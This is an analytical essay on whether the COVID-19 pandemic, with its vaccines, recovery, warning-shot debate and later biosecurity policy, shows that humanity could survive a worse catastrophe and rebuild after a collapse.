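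## Judging how much survival depended on vaccines

New Zealand's isolation worked because a vaccine arrived before the virus spread widely there. Optimists often infer that science would save humanity from a worse pathogen in the same way. That inference holds only if vaccines made a large difference to the outcome of COVID-19 and a vaccine against a worse pathogen could be developed just as quickly.

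### From genome to mass vaccination

Chinese scientists published the genome of SARS-CoV-2 on 11 January 2020, and Moderna injected its first volunteer 65 days later. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech both began large trials on 27 July and reported strong results in November. Britain gave the first dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine outside a trial on 8 December, 332 days after the genome was published, and American regulators authorised the same vaccine three days later. *The Impact of the Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign on All-Cause Mortality* (Agrawal, Sood and Whaley, 2023) gives the usual development time as five to ten years.

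Mass coverage took another year. By 8 December 2021, 45.5% of the world's people had received two doses, according to *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022).

Much of the scientific work behind the vaccines predated the pandemic. Researchers had spent decades on messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, and had learned to alter it so that it provoked less inflammation. A company with this technology needs only a genetic sequence to design a vaccine. Researchers studying the related coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS had also identified the spike protein on the virus's surface as the best target and learned how to hold it in the right shape.

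Funding removed most of the waiting between stages of vaccine development. Companies normally finish one trial before planning the next, and build factories only once they know a product works. In 2020 they overlapped the trials and manufactured doses that they might have had to throw away. Governments took on much of the financial risk by ordering vaccines in advance. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) estimates these advance purchases at $42.7 billion, out of $79.4 billion spent on development, manufacturing and delivery. The total excludes research done before 2020.

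### What was luck

Governments could repeat the spending, overlapping trials and early manufacturing for another disease, but that disease might be harder to vaccinate against. Most people infected with SARS-CoV-2 clear it without treatment, which was an early sign that a vaccine could train the immune system to do the same. The immune system almost never clears HIV, and there is still no licensed HIV vaccine more than 40 years after the virus was discovered.

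Vaccine developers were also fortunate that scientists had recently studied other viruses in the same family. The infection was so common that researchers could count enough trial cases within months, and mild enough that laboratories and factories kept working. Even so, some well-funded attempts failed. Merck, one of the world's largest vaccine makers, abandoned both of its candidates in January 2021, and CureVac's mRNA vaccine prevented only about 48% of cases.

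The COVID-19 vaccines were one success against a tractable virus, which is weak evidence of how often crash programmes succeed in general. Suppose someone starts out considering every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely for a crash programme to produce a good vaccine within a year. After one success in one attempt, the 95% range for the true rate still runs from 16% to 99%. Anyone who uses the eleven months as a forecast should say which family the next virus belongs to and whether people who catch it become immune.

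### Estimates of lives saved

Researchers can only estimate how many people would have died in 2021 without vaccines. Watson and colleagues did this with a transmission model for 185 countries and territories, excluding China. For each one, they worked out how transmission must have changed over time to produce the deaths that occurred, then reran the model without vaccines. They estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in the first year of vaccination based on reported deaths, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths.

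In 2025, John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues estimated a far lower figure of 2.5 million deaths averted from 2020 to 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*. They combined the number of vaccinated people in each age group with assumptions about how many would catch the virus, how many of those would die and how well vaccines prevented death, instead of simulating the spread of the virus.

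| Estimate | Method | Period | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues, excess deaths | Transmission model | December 2020 to December 2021 | 19.8 million |
| Watson and colleagues, reported deaths | Transmission model | December 2020 to December 2021 | 14.4 million |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | Infections × fatality rate × vaccine effectiveness | 2020 to 2024 | 2.5 million |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Comparison of countries as vaccination progressed | January to August 2021 | 2.4 million |

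The estimates differ partly because vaccinated people also infected fewer others, which only a transmission model captures. But Watson and colleagues attribute 79% of their 19.8 million averted deaths to direct protection of the vaccinated. Those 15.5 million deaths are still six times the estimate by Ioannidis and colleagues, so most of the gap must come from how many people each group thought would have caught the virus and died without vaccines.

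Watson and colleagues assumed that without vaccines, people and governments would have behaved exactly as they did with them. Their figures imply about 6.4 million excess deaths before vaccination began and 31.4 million in the following year if there had been no vaccines, almost five times as many. People would surely have reacted to such a rise, as they did in 2020. Britain and other countries relaxed their restrictions because most adults had been vaccinated, yet the scenario without vaccines includes the same relaxation. In The Spectator, Heneghan and Jefferson criticise this assumption and the use of the same relation between age and fatality for every country.

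The estimate of 19.8 million deaths averted is therefore probably too high, but it doesn't necessarily overstate the value of the vaccines. Benjamin and colleagues, who include two of the original modellers, point out that vaccines also let countries lift restrictions, a benefit that the fixed-behaviour scenario leaves out. Without vaccines, some of the harm would have come from longer lockdowns instead of deaths.

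The estimate by Ioannidis and colleagues is probably too low. According to EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination* (2025), about 90% of the lives saved were those of people aged 60 and over, which makes about 2.25 million. If 700 million vaccinated people in this age group later caught the virus, and vaccines prevented 75% of the deaths among them, the estimate implies that only 0.43% would have died unvaccinated. That is about the early fatality estimate for 55-year-olds in rich countries. Many caught the milder Omicron variant, which explains some of the difference, but 0.43% still looks low for a group that includes people in their eighties. A separate model, in *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign*, estimated that vaccines had averted more than 1.5 million deaths in just 12 countries by November 2021.

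UnHerd objects that both groups' calculations assume vaccines save lives, so they could only differ on how many. This is true, but clinical trials and studies of vaccinated people independently support the assumption. Agrawal and colleagues did not rely on that assumption. They compared weekly excess deaths in 43 countries as vaccination progressed at different speeds, a method that could have found no benefit, and found 26% fewer deaths than they would have expected without vaccines. Extending the result to 141 countries, they estimated that vaccines averted 2.4 million deaths in eight months. The weakness of this method is that they had to extrapolate each country's earlier trend in deaths, and epidemics seldom follow smooth trends.

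Vaccines saved millions of people, but humanity's survival did not depend on them. Adding the highest estimate of deaths they prevented, 19.8 million, to the actual toll gives about 42 million deaths, or 0.5% of humanity. That is about one nineteenth of the threshold for a global catastrophe.

### A race between pathogen and vaccine

A deadlier virus would make the timing of a vaccine far more important. The year 2020 gives a starting point, because almost nobody was vaccinated before it ended. WHO's figures imply about 3.6 million excess deaths that year. If the virus had infected the same people but killed ten times as many of them, 36 million would have died. A simple formula allows for changes in behaviour and medical care:

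deaths = 3.6 million × 10 × b × c

Here b is the number of infections divided by the number that actually occurred, and c is the factor by which a breakdown of care raises the fatality rate. If fear led people to cut infections to a third, b would be 1/3 and deaths would fall to 12 million. Deaths are lower still in the feedback model by Weitz and colleagues, where daily deaths level off at the same number however lethal the virus is. In that model, a virus ten times as deadly would infect about a tenth as many people and kill roughly the same 3.6 million.

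Overwhelmed hospitals would instead increase deaths. If patients could not get oxygen or a bed and the fatality rate doubled, c would be 2, and deaths would reach 72 million with no extra caution. If nurses and drivers were absent from work, even more people could die, including people with other illnesses.

A vaccine 100 days after the genome was published would have arrived on 20 April 2020. Countries had by then reported about 170,000 deaths, so at WHO's ratio of excess to reported deaths for 2020, the true number was perhaps 340,000. With ten times the fatality rate, it would have been 3.4 million, and without a vaccine another 32.6 million people would have died in the remaining eight months of the year. If vaccination had then gone as it did in early 2021 and cut deaths by the 26% that Agrawal and colleagues found, 24 million of those people would still have died.

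| A virus ten times as deadly, 2020 only | Deaths | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Same infections, no vaccine | 36 million | 0.5% |
| Caution cuts infections to a third | 12 million | 0.2% |
| Same infections, care breaks down | 72 million | 0.9% |
| Vaccine on day 100, delivered as in 2021 | 28 million | 0.4% |
| Vaccine on day 100, everyone protected at once | 3.4 million | 0.04% |

In this example, inventing the vaccine 232 days sooner would save about 8 million people by the end of 2020. Protecting everyone on the day it became available would save 24 million more. The earlier vaccine would also save more lives in 2021, because more people would be immune when the Delta variant arrived.

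These totals stay below the 10% threshold partly because only about 20% of the world's people caught the virus in 2020. That share and 3.6 million deaths imply a fatality rate of 0.23%, so a virus ten times as deadly would kill 2.3% of those infected. If everyone eventually caught this deadlier virus and no vaccine came, 180 million people would die. A breakdown of care would have to more than quadruple its fatality rate for the pandemic to become a global catastrophe. If the true toll before vaccines was the 6.4 million implied by Watson and colleagues, the starting rate would be higher, and multiplying it by about two and a half would be enough.

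Even 100 days is too long to wait for a vaccine if nothing slows the spread. If infections doubled every three days, they would double 33 times in that period, and a single case would in theory become more than eight billion. Even a rapid vaccine therefore depends on early detection and on people avoiding one another until it arrives.

### Unequal delivery

By the end of the first year of vaccination, 68.8% of people in high-income countries had received a full course, compared with 3.6% in low-income countries. COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, had aimed to cover 20% of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021, but 41 countries missed that target. According to Watson and colleagues, coverage fell short because rich countries bought a disproportionate share of the supply, manufacturers did not meet their contracts with COVAX, some doses arrived close to their expiry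 dates, and many people were hesitant to get vaccinated.

Agrawal and colleagues estimate that sharing the same weekly supply in proportion to population would have saved another 670,000 people by August 2021, 28% more than the actual distribution saved. Most of this gain would have come from vaccinating vulnerable people in poor countries before younger adults in rich ones. Vaccines already existed by then, and better science would not have changed who received them. The speed of the first vaccine is therefore a poor measure of how fast humanity can protect itself, because only a few people were protected at first.

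Some organisations are trying to shorten this delay by stockpiling vaccines. Gavi's *How a new global mpox vaccine stockpile could help the world respond* (2026) describes a reserve intended to give countries faster and fairer access during outbreaks of mpox, a disease related to smallpox. A stockpile can't shorten the delay for a virus that nobody has seen yet.

### Rapid-vaccine capacity in 2025 and 2026

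The 100 Days Mission is the main international effort to speed up vaccines. Its goal, according to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI, 2026), is to make safe, effective and accessible vaccines available within 100 days of a pandemic threat. In 2026, an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire ebolavirus, tested the capacity to respond this quickly in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

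The early steps toward a Bundibugyo vaccine were fast. Lurie and Kelland (2026), who work for CEPI, report in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that CEPI issued the first vaccine contracts within two weeks of the emergency declaration. The Serum Institute of India made enough vaccine substance for the first trials of one candidate in 14 days. Volunteers received the first experimental doses 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time taken in the West African Ebola epidemic. This was no faster than Moderna's 65 days in 2020, although the two counts start from different events.

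On day 100 of the emergency there was no approved vaccine, and disease surveillance and contact tracing were too weak to support a vaccination campaign. By 13 September the outbreak had caused more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). CEPI was seeking $128 million to keep its vaccine programme on schedule, about a three-hundredth of what governments had committed to buying COVID-19 vaccines in advance. Much of the speed of vaccine development in 2020 came from rich governments buying protection for their own citizens, and they do not spend that kind of money on a disease confined to poor countries.

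Funding to prepare for the next emergency is uncertain. In September 2026, Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom pledged $240 million towards CEPI's five-year plan (CEPI, 2026). But *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that health and aid budgets are shrinking, which is one reason health officials now present vaccines as a matter of national security. CEPI has worked with RAND Europe and Brown University on ways to use military capacity for the 100 Days Mission (Brown University Pandemic Center, *Report Release*, 2026).

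The United States, a leading funder of the 2020 vaccine effort, has since cut its support for mRNA vaccines, one of the technologies behind it. On 5 August 2025 HHS, the American health department, announced that its agency for emergency medicines would end or cut back 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million and start no new ones, though some contracts in their final stages could continue. In May it had revoked a nearly $600 million contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*.

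Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, justified the decision by saying that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". Protection against catching COVID-19 faded within months, and new variants weakened it further. Protection against death lasted much better, and even the low end of Ioannidis and colleagues' range is 1.4 million lives saved by COVID-19 vaccines of all types. The decision removes American money from one of the fastest methods of developing vaccines. Rapid development continues, since companies elsewhere still work on mRNA and the Serum Institute's Bundibugyo candidate uses a different technology. HHS named whole-virus vaccines as an alternative, but manufacturers have to grow the virus in bulk before they can make them.

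## Judging what recovered and what was learned

Saying that humanity recovered from COVID-19 can mean that essential systems kept working, that people regained what they had lost, or that the world is now better protected. Each claim needs its own evidence. A country whose power stations never stopped has gained no experience of restarting them, and a country whose economy has returned to its previous size may be no safer from the next virus.

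### Systems that never failed

Food production held up well. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), farmers harvested about 2.7 billion tonnes of cereals in 2019 and about 2.8 billion in each of the next two years. Processing was more fragile. Outbreaks among workers closed many American meat plants, and around the start of May 2020 the industry was slaughtering about 40% fewer pigs than a year earlier, though output was close to normal by mid-June. Even though harvests held up, FAO estimates that almost 90 million more people were undernourished in 2020 than in 2019, largely because they had lost income.

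Electricity systems had an easier time, because lockdowns reduced demand and left grid operators with capacity to spare. Demand fell by a fifth or more in several countries during strict lockdowns. The International Energy Agency estimates that world electricity use fell by about 1% in 2020 and rose by about 6% in 2021. Operators worried most about losing the few people qualified to run control rooms, and New York's operator had some of them live on site. A winter storm caused the worst American power failure of these two years, in Texas in February 2021.

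Payments also continued. Fedwire, which American banks use for large transfers, handled about 168 million of them in 2019, 184 million in 2020 and 204 million in 2021. It stopped for a few hours in February 2021 because of an operational error. Financial markets needed more help. In March 2020 investors rushed to sell even American government bonds for cash, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, bought about $1 trillion of them within a month. It could do this because its staff, computers and credit were intact.

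Governments mostly kept functioning too. About 80 countries and territories postponed a national or local election, but South Korea held a parliamentary election in April 2020 with its highest turnout since 1992. When Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, went into intensive care that month, the foreign secretary took over his duties. Armies seized power in Mali, Myanmar and elsewhere, but for reasons that had little to do with the virus.

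Hospitals came closest to failing. In January 2021, hospitals in Manaus, a Brazilian city of about two million people, ran out of oxygen, and patients suffocated. Air force planes brought oxygen from other parts of Brazil, and lorries brought more from Venezuela. The city recovered because places outside it still had oxygen, fuel, pilots and drivers.

Recovery elsewhere in 2020 and 2021 also relied on systems that had kept working. A restaurant that reopened after three months still had electricity, suppliers and its bank account. Civilizational collapse, in which most of the world's government, food, water and power systems fail at the same time for months or longer, would remove that support. COVID-19 tested whether such systems could keep running, and in some places the test was demanding, but it did not test whether people can rebuild after a collapse.

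Electricity shows how different the two tasks are. Most power stations need electricity for their pumps and controls before they can generate any. Grid operators therefore keep a few that can start on their own, usually with water power or diesel, and use them to start the rest. Spain and Portugal had to do this in April 2025, when almost all of both countries lost power. Spain restored nearly all its supply by the next morning, but it relied on connections to France and Morocco, whose grids were still working. No country had to restart its whole grid because of COVID-19.

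Repair also takes much longer when everyone needs it at once. Suppose the world's factories can build three large transformers of a certain kind a year. If one country loses five, the factories can replace them in 20 months. If countries around the world lose 50, replacing them takes almost 17 years, even if the factories never lose power. Anyone who cites the pandemic as evidence that humanity could recover from a collapse should therefore be able to name something that people rebuilt in 2020 or 2021 without outside help. Examples of things that stayed open or reopened are evidence only of continuity.

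### Losses made good

World output recovered quickly, passing its 2019 level in 2021, but it remained below the level forecast before the pandemic. Output fell about 2.7% in 2020 and grew about 6.6% in 2021, according to later figures from the International Monetary Fund. In January 2020, before it took account of the virus, the Fund had forecast growth of 3.3% for 2020 and 3.4% for 2021.

| World output (2019 = 100) | 2020 | 2021 |
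|---|---|---|
| Actual | 97.3 | 103.7 |
| Forecast in January 2020 | 103.3 | 106.8 |
| Gap | −5.8% | −2.9% |

By the end of 2021, world output had passed its 2019 level but was still about 3% below the pre-pandemic forecast. Even a full return to the forecast path would not recover the output already lost, which adds up to about 9% of a year's production.

The world total also doesn't show the large difference between rich and poor countries. Governments in rich countries supported people and businesses with extra spending and tax relief worth about 12% of a year's output, compared with about 3% in low-income countries. The World Bank estimates that the number of people in extreme poverty rose by about 70 million in 2020. In January 2024 it forecast that people in about a quarter of developing countries, and in about 40% of low-income ones, would still be poorer at the end of that year than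 in 2019.

Health followed nearly the opposite pattern. World life expectancy fell by 1.8 years between 2019 and 2021, to 71.4 years, according to WHO's statistics for 2024. WHO reports that women's life expectancy had fully recovered by 2023, but life expectancy for both sexes combined was still slightly below its 2019 level. Many lower-income regions had returned to their earlier levels or passed them. The Americas suffered the largest setback, and Europe and many richer countries had not fully recovered. Many poor countries may have recovered sooner partly because their life expectancy was already rising quickly, as fewer children died and more people received treatment for HIV.

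Life expectancy for a given year is how long a newborn would live, on average, if that year's death rates at every age never changed. It therefore returns to normal when death rates do, whether the pandemic killed a thousand people or 22.1 million. A recovery in life expectancy shows that death rates have fallen, but it doesn't measure what the survivors lost.

School results can mislead in the same way. In the OECD's tests of 15-year-olds, the average mathematics score across its members, which are mostly rich countries, fell by 15 points between 2018 and 2022. The OECD equates this to about three quarters of a year of learning. Scores in some countries had been falling before the pandemic, so school closures may not explain the whole drop. Poor countries have much less data. The World Bank, UNESCO and UNICEF estimated that 57% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries could not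 read a simple text in 2019 and that 70% could not in 2022, but the 2022 figure came mostly from simulations. Uganda closed its schools, fully or partly, for almost two years.

Average test scores for a given age will improve as younger children replace the ones who missed school. A ten-year-old tested in 2027 was about three when the pandemic began. Good scores that year will show that schools are working again, but not that the pupils of 2020, who will be too old to be in that group, ever caught up.

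Governments paid for much of the economic recovery by borrowing. Public debt worldwide rose from about 84% of annual output in 2019 to about 99% in 2020, and was still over 90% in 2023. Borrowing was sensible, since it lets a government keep people fed and businesses solvent in an emergency. But higher debt and interest payments leave countries less able to borrow in the next one, and many poor countries could borrow little even before the pandemic.

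Because of these differences, a claim that the world "recovered" needs to specify what was measured, against what baseline, and for which people. Leaving these out is most obviously a mistake when someone cites growth in the world economy as proof that people in general recovered, or cites growth in 2021 without mentioning the fall in 2020 that made it so fast.

### The warning-shot argument

Even a complete recovery would only have returned the world to its 2019 level of protection. Optimists often add that the pandemic will have made people safer, because they now take such dangers seriously. They see COVID-19 as a warning shot, a smaller disaster that could prompt protection against a larger one of the same kind.

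Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from AI, argued in 2022 that the pandemic was evidence against this hope. Early in 2021 he had urged people worried about global risks to work on pandemic policy, partly as practice for AI. The test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that can make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts.

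Soares thought restricting risky pathogen research was a fairly easy task. Governments paid for much of it, few people had a stake in it, and a pandemic had just killed millions and cost trillions of dollars. Yet by late 2022 there was no global ban or anything comparable, and governments were still funding the research while spending little on measures that might help. With AI, companies have huge commercial interests in moving fast, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Soares reasoned that if governments could not agree to ban risky pathogen research after COVID-19, they would be very unlikely to agree on the harder problem of AI after a smaller disaster.

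Soares considered two objections to the conclusion. One was that AI might need only small or imprecise government action, which Soares found hard to understand. The other was that sensible advisers were still too junior in 2021 and would have more influence in 20 years. Soares had some sympathy for this idea but doubted that senior advisers make much difference. Soares thought anyone relying on a future warning shot has to explain why sensible advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

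One reply was that a single case is weak evidence, because governments can be good at one task and bad at another that looks easier. For example, suppose someone thinks it equally likely that governments reform after 60% of major warnings or after only 20%. A failure to reform has a probability of 40% on the first view and 80% on the second, so one failure raises the probability of the pessimistic view from 50% to 67%. One later success would lower it to 40%. Soares treats the failure as stronger evidence than this, because a government that fails at an easy task is more likely to fail at a hard one than a government that fails at a task of average difficulty. How much more likely depends on whether restricting the research really was easy.

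A disaster with an undisputed cause might produce a clearer demand for reform than COVID-19 did. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether SARS-CoV-2 came from animals or from a laboratory. People who think it came from a market see the pandemic as a warning about the wildlife trade and as weak evidence about risky experiments. Many microbiologists defended such experiments as a way to prepare for outbreaks.

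Critics also pointed to dangers that governments had dealt with. Many computer programs stored years as two digits and might have failed at the end of 1999. Governments and businesses spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and few serious failures followed. In 1994 fragments of a comet struck Jupiter. Four years later, at Congress's urging, NASA set out to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within a decade. It reached 90% around 2010.

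These successes had advantages that pandemic reform lacks. The computer problem had a fixed date and a known repair, and the owners of the programs stood to lose most if they did nothing. Countries that did much less also had few failures, so it is unclear how much of the spending was necessary. The asteroid survey was cheap and almost nobody opposed it. Even so, astronomers had found fewer than half of the asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, the deadline by which Congress had asked NASA to find 90% of them. The examples show that governments sometimes act on warnings, but Soares's argument does not depend on their never doing so. A defender of the argument replied that AI would require governments to do better than they ever had, and that the pandemic was probably the best chance to find out whether outside advocates could get them to do so.

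The third reply was that two and a half years is too short a test, since campaigners often expect a major law to take six to ten years. If a reform has a 15% chance of passing each year, the chance that it has not passed after two years and nine months (January 2020 to October 2022) is 64%. An advocate of reform could therefore reasonably have asked for more time in 2022. More time has now passed, and the chance that such a reform has not passed after six and a half years is 35%.

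### What governments have done since

The United States has come closest to doing what Soares thought governments would not. In May 2024 the White House tightened its rules for risky pathogen research. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that the pandemic and concerns about American-funded work in Wuhan spurred the change. The new rules sent more experiments to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write stricter rules. They missed the deadline. In September the American magazine Reason (2025) reported signs that the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, was still paying for risky work.

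The replacement came out on 28 July 2026, more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also do serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Research that might have such a result can go ahead only after an independent body has reviewed it and recommended funding. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of this research.

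The ban has large gaps, some deliberate. It does not cover privately funded laboratories that receive no federal money, and according to the policy, stopping all such research would require further legislation. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves certain foreign institutions. Funding agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions, and the institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review panels. The 2025 suspension of potentially dangerous projects continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the new reviews are in place.

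Scientists disagree about whether the policy will reduce the risk. ASM (2026), the American Society for Microbiology, objected that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. One of the society's officers said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, expected the result to depend on how officials apply the policy. He said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that it could be anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive".

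A second American reform concerns companies that make DNA to order, which can screen orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens. According to Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, guidance that NIH issued on 13 November 2026 requires federally funded scientists, from 13 July 2027, to buy only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy. Other customers can still buy from suppliers that don't follow it. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close that gap.

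These measures weaken Soares's factual premise, since the government that funds the most medical research has now banned funding for the most dangerous experiments. The premise still partly holds, because Soares was asking whether the world could coordinate, and a president can restrict federal grants without persuading another country, or even Congress. Agreements among many countries have gone much more slowly.

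WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it does not bind any country yet. It will take effect only after 60 countries have ratified it, and none can sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous outbreaks and receive a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to WHO in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. That would address the kind of unequal vaccine supply seen in 2021.

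The dispute is about what countries and companies would owe each other, and when. Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) describes rival proposals from African countries and the European Union. Both include binding contracts and a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, but they differ on where samples and data should be kept, on what terms others could use them, and when users would have to share the benefits. More than 80 countries had drafted standard contracts by December 2025. Others want the annex to set only minimum terms and leave WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, gave the negotiators another year. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that, as of 13 November, governments still aimed to finish by the May 2027 assembly, seven years after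 the first wave.

The UN General Assembly failed to reach consensus on a pandemic declaration that was not binding and committed countries to very little. Leaders were due to approve it by consensus on 25 September 2026, but the United States and a few other countries objected. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026) reports that the assembly passed it on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against and New Zealand and Paraguay abstaining. In a July draft from the United Nations (2026), leaders recognised progress since 2023 but remained "concerned that the world is still insufficiently prepared".

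One international reform has taken effect. In 2024 WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks, and added a level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". The amendments came into force in September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them. The United States had rejected them that July.

Any assessment of the protection added since the pandemic should also count the protection lost. President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. WHO's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than WHO had first proposed. IHME estimates that international aid for health also fell by about a fifth in 2025, to $39 billion. The United States has also cut its support for mRNA vaccines. Some earlier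 proposals for more protection had already failed, including $30 billion for pandemic preparedness that Congress dropped from President Biden's main spending bill. The World Bank set up a Pandemic Fund in 2022 to help poorer countries prepare, with about $2 billion in initial contributions, but WHO and the World Bank had estimated that the world needed about $10 billion more in international funding every year.

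Nobody has a reliable way to add up these changes. A ban on risky experiments lowers the chance that a pandemic starts, while weaker surveillance abroad raises the chance that one spreads unnoticed, and there is no common scale for comparing the two effects. The evidence does not support a confident claim that the world is safer than it was in 2019. Such claims often rely on lists of agreements and pledges. Readers can check whether each item is in force, whom it binds, and whether anyone has funded it.

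### Learning that is too specific

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who has worked on global catastrophic risks, pointed out in 2015 that even a warning that leads to reform may protect people only against a repeat of the same disaster. Advocates of biosecurity often cite the 1918 influenza, but hardly anyone treats it as a warning about nuclear weapons, and Beckstead doubted that a worse pandemic would change that.

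The preparations for COVID-19 support Beckstead, since what was learned about one kind of pandemic was sometimes too specific to apply to another. The UK's official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. British plans assumed an influenza pandemic whose spread could not be stopped. They concentrated on coping with the consequences, so officials had given little thought to suppressing the disease.

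Governments can learn very well from one danger when the next resembles it. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people in South Korea. Tests had been slow to reach hospitals, so the government changed the law to let regulators approve new ones quickly in an emergency. By March 2020 the country was testing more than 10,000 people a day for COVID-19. Taiwan had likewise reorganised its defences after SARS in 2003. These are better examples of successful warning shots than anything that has followed COVID-19 so far, and they came from outbreaks thousands of times smaller. The number of deaths is therefore a poor guide to how much a government will learn. In South Korea the failure was recent and obvious, and the government could fix it alone.

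Most reforms since COVID-19 are also specific to pandemics. Research rules, vaccine-sharing contracts and DNA screening might all help against another pathogen, and DNA screening could matter most if someone made the pathogen on purpose. None would help feed people after a volcanic eruption dimmed the sun, or restart a power grid after a nuclear war.

One exception is the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, two months after Soares made the warning-shot argument. The Act required federal officials to assess threats that could seriously harm or end civilization and to plan for meeting people's basic needs if one occurred. The resulting assessment, which RAND published in 2024, covered asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and AI as well as pandemics. Congress had asked officials to think beyond the last disaster, but the assessment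 did not itself add food reserves or protect power stations.

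## Deciding whether recovery lowers extinction risk

No country had to rebuild its food, water or power systems after COVID-19, so the pandemic can't directly show that people would manage it. Some optimists still treat the matter as settled. In *The Ultimate Resource*, Adalja, an infectious disease physician, lists COVID-19 with the Black Death, HIV and the 1918 influenza as shocks to which humans have shown resilience. Adalja also argues that immune systems vary so much that almost any outbreak would leave "a substantial proportion of the population alive to rebuild". That is a reason to expect survivors, but it doesn't show whether they would rebuild.

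Luisa Rodriguez examined part of this question in a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. She assumes that a catastrophe has already made the world's critical systems fail for more than six months, and considers whether humanity would then die out within about a generation. She does not estimate how likely such catastrophes are.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
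|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | Fairly unlikely |

One sentence in the study describes extinction as "fairly likely" in the 99.99% case. This contradicts the rest of the text, and a commenter flagged it as a slip, so it is not a reliable statement of the study's finding.

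These judgments are educated guesses. Rodriguez spent between one and ten hours on most of the questions, relied heavily on popular books and interviews with experts, and calls the study a first step. Even the mildest case in the study is about 180 times as deadly as COVID-19.

### How survivors would feed themselves

Survivors would begin with whatever was left in shops, warehouses and grain stores. Rodriguez estimates that these supplies would last four billion people from a few months to a year. She expects violent competition to reduce the population to between 10 and 100 million, who could then live on what remained for one to ten years or more. The estimate rests on poor data and assumes that people eat the food before it spoils.

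After that, people would have to farm, fish, hunt or gather. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and Rodriguez thinks at least a tenth of them would have the land and supplies to continue. Others would have to learn, and could fail. In the nineteenth century, more than 100 men of the Franklin Expedition died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills that Inuit communities, who lived well there, had built up over generations. Rodriguez replies that survivors would have books, and found that a single survival handbook contained almost all the knowledge that several such expeditions had lacked. That doesn't show that hungry beginners could use the information in time.

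In the climate models that Rodriguez cites, a nuclear war between the United States and Russia cools the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C but the Southern Hemisphere by only 5 to 10°C, so farming might continue in Australia and New Zealand. The cooling would last about ten years at most.

Rodriguez doubts that losing half of humanity would cause a worldwide collapse, and most of the experts she interviewed agreed. One commenter on the study considered such a collapse almost impossible, because half the people would need half the food and could run the better half of the farms, oil wells and power stations. Another replied that workers would stay at home if a disease was on course to kill half the population, and that the army could not replace them. COVID-19 can't settle this dispute, because most people of working age faced a far smaller risk of death when they went to work.

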